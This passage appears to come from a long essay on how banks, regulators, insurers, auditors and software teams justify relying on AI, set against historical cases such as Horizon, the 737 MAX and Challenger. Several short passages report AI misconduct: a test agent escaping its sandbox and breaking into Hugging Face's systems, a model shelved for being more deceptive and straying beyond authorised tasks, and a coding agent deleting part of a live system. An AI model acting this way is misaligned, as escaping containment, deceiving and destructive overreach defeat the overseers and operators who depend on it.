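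A bank that buys a model usually knows less about it than the developer does. The supplier may keep the training data and design secret, and may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. The bank could then be using a different model from the one it tested.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers about AI. Its summary, Bank of England (2026), reports that several participants thought their usual way of validating models could not continue as generative AI and agents spread. In their view, understanding how inputs led to outputs was no longer a workable test for the most complex models. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

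These firms would prefer a standard they can meet, but the Financial Stability Board takes a similar view. It accepts limited explainability if a bank compensates with other controls, such as narrower uses, stress tests, comparison with an alternative model or closer human review. It is more willing to accept an opaque system for detecting fraud than for deciding who gets a loan. If the controls aren't enough, it advises the bank to consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse.

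Human bankers should always be able to explain the use of AI to customers and regulators, according to a European Banking Authority official quoted in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). A bank can easily describe its procedures, but explaining why a model refused a particular applicant is much harder. The available methods can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

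### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The American guidance on models, SR 26-2, took effect in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI. On 4 November the OCC, one of the agencies behind the guidance, partly filled that gap with a framework for bank examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", the US government's new official name for AI of every kind.

The OCC describes sixteen components of good control, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. Suppose a bank wants an agent to refund disputed card payments. To follow the components, the bank might write down what the agent may do, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. It would consider what a wrong refund would cost and whether staff could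 reverse it. It would also name an executive responsible for the agent, monitor rare but serious errors as well as average performance, and practise switching the agent off and handling refunds without it.

How strict these controls are depends on what would happen if the system failed, not on how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach is sensible, and it doesn't require an examiner to understand either system. The hospital managers at Urbanside reasoned the same way when they accepted an X-ray tool that could only change the order of the queue.

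The approach depends on someone judging the consequences correctly. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "catastrophic", which made relying on a single sensor look acceptable. Classifying each use separately can also hide a shared risk. If a bank has 200 minor uses of AI that all depend on one supplier's model, a bad update could break them all on the same day. The OCC says its framework doesn't require banks to add up their AI risks.

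The framework has little legal force. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster still recommends it to banks as a guide to what examiners may consider, so it may influence banks. But a bank's own reviewer who objects to an AI system can't tell managers they are breaking a rule.

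The OCC discloses in a footnote that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. The agency was therefore relying on human review, the justification for using AI that financial regulators elsewhere have questioned most.

### Doubts about the human check

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop, approving each output before it takes effect, for everything an agent does (Seers 2026, Reuters). She cited a Cambridge survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used agentic AI, though trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk operational tasks.

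The Bank's description of its own AI use sounds more traditional. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a speaker who called it "a copilot, not an autopilot", with "a human somewhere in the loop". The two statements are compatible, since an assistant that drafts text for an employee is easier to supervise than an agent making payments. But having a human "somewhere in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the person could notice a mistake in time.

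The Financial Stability Board calls it a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight of AI. It says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers had much of the ability but not enough authority.

Work done by agents is also hard to check, because they can take hundreds of steps and make an error in any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps and has an independent 0.1 percent chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. A reviewer who sees only the final result may miss the error, but reading every step may take longer than doing the job by hand.

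The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything, but this works slowly when the AI is accurate. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 300 outputs in a row about 5 percent of the time, so a bank would need roughly that many cases to tell careful reviewers from people who just click "approve". The bank would learn much faster by inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches.

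Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested focusing less on checking individual outputs and more on keeping somebody accountable for the whole process. Accountability matters more for AI than for staff in one respect, because an AI system, unlike an employee, has no career to lose by cutting corners, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. Punishing the deployer gives it a reason to be careful, but the deployer still has to put controls in place before the system acts. DeBardeleben recommends that whatever proposes an action should never be the only thing that approves and audits it.

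Some of those controls will have to be automatic. Breeden said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Knight Capital's staff watched its losses grow in 2012 because nothing stopped the orders automatically. But a kill switch helps only if something detects the fault quickly, and stopping every agent at once could cause other problems.

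### Four bases of trust

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecoms, defence, banking, government and aviation. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else, but they had different reasons for thinking a system met that description, which the researchers sorted into four kinds.

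*Operational trust* comes from watching results in use. A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines said that customers had for decades used optimisation programs whose workings they couldn't see, and that what matters is to "keep on measuring the outcome". He found AI most valuable for reorganising crews during disruptions, when a bad plan becomes obvious within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning. This kind of trust is weak where errors go unnoticed or the first one could be disastrous.

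*Engineering trust* comes from a disciplined process of design and testing. A consultant on underwater robots described breaking a client's vision of one-button operation into about 250 parts and taking each seriously. Engineers on one project extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and its fail-safe shut it down. An architect of driver-assistance systems said that his field did not yet have methods to show that AI met the target of one failure in 100 million hours.

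Institutions that rely on *statistical trust* accept that outputs vary and ask whether enough of them fall within a tolerable range. An architect of defence surveillance systems said an agent could "iterate 100 times" until its answer was close enough, as long as the underlying facts were correct.

Repeating attempts helps only if there is a way to tell which answers are good. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's attempts are right, and an automatic check passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. About 2.4 percent of the answers that pass (0.02/0.82) will be wrong, however many attempts the agent is allowed. The company can lower that share only with a better check or a better agent.

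Institutions that use *containment-based trust* treat the model as untrustworthy and rely on barriers around it. A design owner at a renewable energy provider took this "zero-trust" view and also advised colleagues to "box it in and prove it", which combines containment with engineering.

Containment can fail too. DeBardeleben describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which an agent, instructed to find and exploit security holes, escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals for the test, so the test environment was the main safeguard.

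The four categories are useful, but they are based on what a small sample of people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, said about their own organisations. One interviewee's figures suggest that staff can use AI widely before their institution states any reason for it. At a national government ministry, 94 percent of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it.

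### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. In December the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

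| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

Each company sets its own minimum standards and must hire its auditor a month before they are due. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its standards without establishing that they are adequate. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

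People disagree about who is qualified to do this work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that non-profit evaluators have the most experience testing advanced models, but that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Commercial assessment firms also want the business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still fair. Shapiro raised it about all guardians in 1987.

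The companies choose their auditors and, according to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), also pay them. Rating agencies had the same arrangement. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, instead compares AI auditors with accounting firms, whose clients also pay them. But the AI accord provides neither the common standards that accountants work to nor an equivalent of the public board that has inspected the auditors of listed companies in the United States since the Enron scandal.

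Existing certificates don't show that a model is safe. The Financial Stability Board mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for which a company must pass an outside audit. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company can still release an unsafe model. Testing the models themselves is harder, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

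A body that served the whole industry might solve part of the problem, because no single company could dismiss it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and which can fine or expel them. A body that couldn't fine or expel companies would be much weaker. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

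### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers have a better reason than most auditors to judge AI accurately, because they pay when they are wrong. Some have tried to avoid covering it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

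Insurers worry about opacity because it is hard to price a risk without knowing when the system will fail. Correlated failures are probably a bigger worry. An insurer can survive a large claim from one customer, but if thousands of customers use the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Pooling risks would then no longer protect the insurer, just as pooling mortgages into securities failed to protect investors when house prices fell.

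Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's answers were correct 95 percent of the time when Armilla tested it and later only 85 percent, the customer might have a claim. The insurer has to measure the system before selling such a policy, which adds an outcome test that the buyer may not have done. The policy's price also gives some information about the system's risk, at least if the insurer keeps enough of that risk.

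An exclusion is weaker evidence, because it may mean that the insurer thinks AI is dangerous or only that it has too few past claims to set a price. A company whose policy excludes AI may also keep using it as before and bear the risk itself, perhaps without noticing the exclusion.

### Developers' decisions about release

Most buyers can't test a new model for deception or dangerous skills, so they depend on the developer to hold back a bad one. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

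Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of a company's standards than a published policy. But the company set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. Customers learn that OpenAI's standards were strict enough to stop one model, but not whether they would stop every model that should be stopped. Boeing's engineers also ran a simulator test of MCAS that went badly, and the aircraft still went into service.

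A model can behave well and still be too dangerous to release widely. DeBardeleben recounts that Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but offered the less restricted Mythos only through a trusted-access programme because of the damage its hacking skills could do. The US government later barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended the models for everyone. A bank that had built a service on either model would have lost that service, even though neither the model nor the bank was at fault. Institutions that rely on a model therefore have good reason to practise working without it.

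### AI-written code

Institutions have gone furthest in relying on AI in software development, and their practices are easiest to study there because many projects keep a public record of every change. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. The share is probably much higher now, because models have improved greatly since then.

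Figures from inside companies are harder to compare. The aviation lead interviewed by Bosch and colleagues put AI's share of production code at 22 percent. A large international insurer told the Financial Stability Board that its AI tool wrote six million lines in 2025 and that about 80 percent of its developers used it. None of these figures shows how much of the code people read. At 300 lines an hour, an assumed but fairly ordinary pace for careful review, six million lines would take 20,000 hours to read. That is about a year of full-time work for eleven people, which a large insurer could afford.

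There is some evidence that people do review AI's work. Watanabe and colleagues, in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), examined 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted to open-source projects. The projects accepted about 84 percent of the changes, and about 55 percent of those accepted went in unmodified. The other 45 percent needed revision, so a person, or perhaps another program, was checking them. But the unmodified changes may have been correct, or reviewers may have missed their errors. Volunteers reviewing code for a project they care about may also be stricter than employees with a deadline.

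Xu and colleagues (2025) found that after GitHub introduced its Copilot assistant, core developers of open-source projects, who know a project best, reviewed about 6.5 percent more code and wrote about 19 percent less of their own. If this continues for years, fewer people may have the knowledge of a program that Naur thought only its builders could have.

Programmers' own accounts of AI's benefits also need checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on about half. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the results suggested a speedup, though developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without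 AI. But the developers' misjudgement in the first trial is still a good reason to discount surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

Evidence on quality is less encouraging, though it too comes from older tools. A Carnegie Mellon University study by He and colleagues compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. Adopting Cursor was followed by a large increase in code output, which faded after a month or two. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 percent and code complexity by about 40 percent, and these increases lasted. Many such warnings never lead to a failure, so the study is stronger evidence that the code became harder to maintain than that it broke more often.

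Outages matter more to users, but outsiders seldom learn enough to identify the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee whose account had overly broad permissions. In March the newspaper reported on an internal Amazon note that linked a series of incidents partly to changes made with AI. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that the AI had taken from an outdated internal page.

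Even if both explanations are true, Amazon's controls could still be at fault, because a company that gives an agent an employee's permissions has decided how much damage the agent can do. Amazon also tightened its review of such changes, which suggests it did not see the problem as purely human error.

Counting outages that involve AI wouldn't show whether AI-written code is worse. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a company's changes, and each is half as likely to cause an outage as a change made by a person. AI's changes would still cause two-thirds of the outages (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.2 for people). To learn which is safer, the company would have to record who or what wrote each change, who reviewed it and whether it later failed, and then compare changes of similar difficulty.

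Many companies now also use AI to review and test code. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues insisted that separate AI systems should write the code and the tests, because a system that writes both will "test what you implemented and not what you should". This is good practice, but two models trained on much the same code may make the same mistakes, as separate human teams often do. A company can measure this overlap by planting known faults in the code and counting how many both systems miss.

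## What separated justified reliance from disaster, and what that predicts for AI

It is too early to know which of these uses of AI will turn out well. The older cases have outcomes, so comparing them may suggest what to look for. The table separates 737s with MCAS from earlier airliners and divides the two banking models by how people used them. The last column gives a judgement about the evidence available at the time, regardless of what happened later.

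| Case | Main grounds | When errors showed | Independent evaluator? | Same conditions as the record? | Who bore the losses | Doubters heard? | Institutions relying on it | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of ABS CDOs | Certification, rules, peers | After years, then all at once | No, issuers paid | No, new product | Banks, insurers, investors | Hardly | Most of the market | No |
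| Black-Scholes for quoting prices | Peers, past use | Daily | Yes, the other trader | No, after 1987 | Trading firms | Yes | Most options traders | Yes |
| Gaussian copula for booking profits | Peers, auditors' rules | Over years | No, peers used the same model | No, after 2007 | Banks' shareholders | Yes, with little effect | Most dealers | No |
| Horizon | Past use, supplier's word, court presumption | Monthly, but blamed on branches | Not until 2012 | Nobody had checked the record | Sub-postmasters | Not for years | One | No |
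| IRS Master File | Past use | Within months, if taxpayers lose | Partly | Mostly | Taxpayers, government | Yes, with slow results | One | Yes, for old functions |
| Airliners before the MAX | Past use, certification, trust in makers | Quickly, in public | Partly | Mostly | Passengers, then airlines and makers | Often, after crashes | Airlines worldwide | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Older 737s' record, certification | Quickly, in public | Weakly | No, MCAS was new | Passengers, then Boeing and airlines | No | Dozens of airlines | Airlines at first, FAA no |
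| Lithium | Outcome tests | Within months, in trials | Partly, chance assigned the patients | Yes | Patients | Yes, trials answered them | Doctors worldwide | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Peers, maker's figure, convenience | Only if hospitals compared records | Not before adoption | No, hospitals differ | Patients | Slowly | Hundreds of hospitals | No |
| Proofs checked by computer | Mechanical check | At once | Yes, several checkers | Yes | Other mathematicians | Yes, they attack the checkers | Mathematicians worldwide | Yes, if the statement is right |

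### Which features track the outcome

How opaque an artifact was doesn't predict whether relying on it was justified or disastrous. Nobody can fully explain how lithium works, yet the evidence for it is among the best in the table. MCAS was a fairly simple program, and Fujitsu's engineers could explain many of Horizon's faults. Opacity matters indirectly, because an institution that can't inspect an artifact needs other evidence that it works, and several of these institutions never got any.

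Justified reliance differed from disaster most clearly in whether errors reached someone who recognised them as the artifact's and could act on them. Quick feedback alone isn't enough, since Horizon's false shortfalls appeared every month but the Post Office read them as theft. Hospitals had both Epic's scores and their patients' diagnoses, but for three years hardly any published a comparison. Doctors who prescribed encainide saw that it suppressed extra heartbeats but had no way to see that it increased deaths.

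It also matters whether an artifact's record comes from the job it is doing now. Buyers of ABS CDOs relied on the record of ordinary mortgage securities, and the FAA relied on the record of older 737s. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued to regulators that MCAS had worked well in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. Black-Scholes is an exception, because traders could keep using it to quote option prices after 1987 even though it no longer described those prices.

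Independent evaluators matter most where errors are slow to appear or hidden. Airliners kept getting safer while the manufacturers' own engineers did most of the certification work, because public crashes would eventually have exposed a lax evaluator. The rating agencies could go years without such a check. Independent evaluators can also do little without access to the system they are evaluating, which Seema Misra's expert witness lacked.

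Nearly every case had doubters, but only in some did anybody have to answer them. Quants openly criticised the Gaussian copula, and banks kept using it. Kroll and colleagues report that the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank had a model showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and that the department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. Doubters of lithium and of proof assistants were better placed because they could demand a trial or try to break the checker.

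Who bore the losses seems to affect how long the harm lasts. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after its first crash, whereas the Post Office prosecuted people on evidence from its Horizon software for more than a decade. But who bore the losses doesn't separate good reliance from bad, since passengers died both in airliners that deserved reliance and in those that didn't. The number of institutions relying on an artifact affects the size of the damage more than its likelihood.

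This comparison is partly circular. Reliance counts as justified when good evidence supports it, so the table will nearly always list reliance on an artifact with a sound outcome test as justified. The comparison is more informative about which substitutes for a test failed. Certification, legal rules and imitation failed repeatedly, and past performance failed when the job had changed.

### Normal accidents

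The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually fail however hard people try to prevent it. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory, which depends on two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

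Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four small failures combined. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that if a system of this kind could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon it, shrink it or redesign it.

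Knight Capital fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents best. The combination of old code, a reused setting and one forgotten server was ruinous, though each was harmless alone, and the staff's attempted repair made things worse. Few of the other cases fit. MCAS relied on a single sensor, a preventable design mistake of the sort he distinguishes from normal accidents. Horizon wasn't tightly coupled, since the Post Office had months to investigate a shortfall before anyone went to court.

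Whether the financial crisis was a normal accident is disputed. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (Palmer and Maher, 2010) treats it as one, though it also considers wrongdoing, and recommends a simpler and more loosely coupled financial system. *The meltdown was not an accident* (Perrow, 2010) argues that key people knew what risks they were imposing on their firms and on everyone else, and that complexity only made it easier to deceive. Perrow deserves credit for rejecting such a prominent example of his own theory. But his argument seems too strong for ABS CDOs, because MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the rating agencies saw the danger and ignored it, and many banks kept the supposedly safest tranches for themselves.

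Coupling is still a useful idea for AI because it determines how long people have to correct a mistake. Unlike an agent that makes payments, one that drafts a letter for an employee to send is loosely coupled to the world.

### Normalisation of deviance

Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in January 1986 after engineers had warned against it. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets. The gas wasn't supposed to touch the seals, but it had eroded them on several earlier flights. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, so NASA flew again. Every safe return made the next approval easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A joint failed on *Challenger*, and seven astronauts died.

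The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same pattern in the loss of a second shuttle. Insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank during launch, which the design did not allow. After engineers accepted the first incidents, they took later ones as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Their experience became an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger departures from the design. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

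NASA's shuttles had made 24 successful flights before the *Challenger* disaster. If each flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, a run of 24 successes would still happen about one time in twenty. The record was therefore strong evidence against a risk much higher than 12 percent, but it couldn't show that the shuttle was safe. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights ended in disaster.

Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam. But the senior officials who reviewed each launch depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. NASA's internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and could not run its own tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it did not require anyone to hide anything.

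Several of the cases look similar. Fujitsu kept correcting duplicate cash entries one at a time, and JPMorgan's investment office kept breaching its risk limits. MCAS fits less well, because Boeing had no long series of MCAS faults to get used to before the first crash. The theory also doesn't describe the Post Office after 2013, because the engineers Vaughan studied sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe.

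The theory's main difficulty is that engineers also learn by accepting anomalies. Every shuttle flight produced many, and NASA would never have flown if it had stopped for all of them. It did ground the fleet for problems it considered serious, such as a cracked fuel duct. The theory gives little help in deciding beforehand which anomalies deserve that treatment, though it is easy to say after an accident.

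### High-reliability organisations

A group at Berkeley instead studied dangerous organisations that seldom fail. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts examine flight operations on American aircraft carriers. They observe that a carrier is too complicated for anyone, aboard or ashore, to know every task that keeps its aircraft flying safely. The crew still runs flights safely, which is good evidence that reliable work doesn't require any one person to understand the whole.

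Later researchers tried to identify what such organisations have in common. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary, these organisations value maintenance as well as innovation, investigate small irregularities, give people overlapping duties so that they check one another, and study failures without looking first for someone to blame. The successes in the table fit this description fairly well. Aviation investigators treat crashes this way, and mathematicians do something similar when they try to break their own proof checkers, whereas the Post Office did almost the reverse.

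Still, a deck crew sees at once when a landing goes wrong. A hospital that buys a sepsis model doesn't get that immediate feedback, and copying the crew's habits won't provide it. The research also has a narrow base. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies covered particular units, which may not have been typical of their organisations. It suggests that reliable organisations probably keep some pointless routines too, and describes a gun drill in which nobody could explain what one soldier was doing until a First World War veteran recognised that he was holding the horses.

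Perrow reports in his encyclopedia entry that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow is not a neutral judge. But the two theories conflict less than their supporters suggest, because good habits can make accidents much rarer without eliminating them.

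### Well-founded beliefs that turn out false

An artifact can fail even when everyone had good reasons to rely on it. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls this an epistemic accident. Its example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing straps between them. Engineers expected any tear to stop at a strap, and they had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. The theory behind the design was sound by the standards of the time, but it was wrong about how an old, corroded fuselage would tear.

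Investigators of the Aloha accident put much of the blame on the airline's maintenance, but the airline replied that it had met all the FAA's requirements. If Downer is right, Aloha was justified reliance with a bad outcome. Downer expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, which would include most of AI.

### A small sample, chosen for its disasters

Ten rows are very few. If each of the seven features between the first and last columns were a yes-or-no answer settled by a coin toss, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one matched the outcome in eight or more of the ten cases.

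The way these cases were selected is a more serious problem, because most of them are famous for having gone wrong. Perrow complains that when investigators find two conditions present after an accident, they blame those conditions, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and no accident. After a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the population or some other condition had been different. There may likewise be hundreds of untested hospital programs that work well and that nobody has written about.

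A better study would start before the outcomes were known. Researchers could list every AI tool that 200 hospitals bought in one year, record the features in the table, and check the outcomes five years later.

Some of the disasters also had little to do with trust. The Post Office concealed evidence for years, and Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Better evidence may help an institution that relies too easily on an artifact, but not if somebody is withholding it.

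### Five predictions about AI

These weaknesses are a reason to state predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Once laws, contracts or insurance policies require a certificate for AI systems, buyers should spend less on their own tests, and developers should drift towards the most lenient certifier. Fund managers needed a AAA rating whatever they thought of it, and a hospital that may buy only certified software will likewise need the certificate. The prediction is wrong if buyers of certified systems keep testing as much as before and still reject some.

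Institutions that trust one version of a model will tend to trust the next, because it has the same name, supplier and contract, and busy departments will not want to repeat the tests. Many institutions will therefore be running models newer than their test reports, which an auditor could check by comparing dates. The prediction is wrong if most institutions repeat their full tests before each change and sometimes refuse an update because of the results.

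Human review will become a formality as errors get rarer. A reviewer who reads 200 outputs a day from a model with a 2 percent error rate will come across four errors a day. If the rate falls to 0.02 percent, that becomes one error every 25 working days. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of a situation they aren't controlling. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in the road while its safety driver was supposed to be watching. If this is right, reviewers will spend less time on each output as models improve, and they will catch a smaller share of deliberately planted errors. If the catch rate holds steady instead, the prediction is wrong. Institutions that plant errors often may avoid the problem, since their reviewers will keep seeing errors.

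A nominal check isn't always a disaster. A model with a 0.02 percent error rate and no effective review lets through fewer errors than a model with a 2 percent error rate and a reviewer who catches nine in ten. The danger is that an institution will count on the nominal reviewer as well as the model when it decides what the model may do.

Companies will loosen the limits on AI agents after periods without serious errors, even if they have no other new evidence that the agents are safe. This prediction applies Vaughan's theory to permissions. An agent that has made 1,000 payments without a serious error could still make one in every 350 payments on average, but a manager may well raise its spending limit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the companies that build AI. The researchers concede that a company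 may relax its safety policy because it has learned something, and they propose a way to tell learning from drift. Policy revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. The same test would work for a bank's agents. The prediction is wrong if limits change mainly after new test results, and tighten when those results are bad.

Harm will last longest where the people harmed lack standing. Sub-postmasters had neither the records nor the credibility to challenge Horizon, and each fought alone. Kroll and colleagues describe a more recent example, a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs, and no patient could have noticed this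 from their own treatment. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how long errors last after the first complaint when they affect banks' business customers and when they affect benefit claimants or job applicants. If errors of similar size are corrected equally fast for both groups, the prediction is wrong. The prediction relies heavily on Horizon, but it is probably the safest of the five because the mechanism is so general.

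### Records that expire

The comparison with older artifacts fails in several ways, most obviously because AI models change much faster. The IRS has sixty years of experience with its Master File. A bank that wants to be 95 percent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error. At 500 cases a day, that takes 60 days, so if the supplier replaces the model every six weeks, the bank will never see enough cases from any one version.

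Past performance, the most common justification in the table, is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for almost anything else institutions rely on. Institutions will have to depend more on the tests they can run before each change.

### Many institutions, few models

Many institutions share a few models, or build their products on them. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. The FSB (2025) pointed out that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology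 for different tasks.

Sharing a model can make failures happen together without raising their average number. Imagine 100 banks, each with a model that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least one bank's model will fail about every ten days, but ten will practically never fail together. If the banks all use the same model, all 100 will fail at once about every three years. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in which faulty updates to one popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

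Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm separately but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the firms make the same errors.

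Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had nothing obvious in common. The models are old now, but if the pattern has held, today's better models share even more of their errors.

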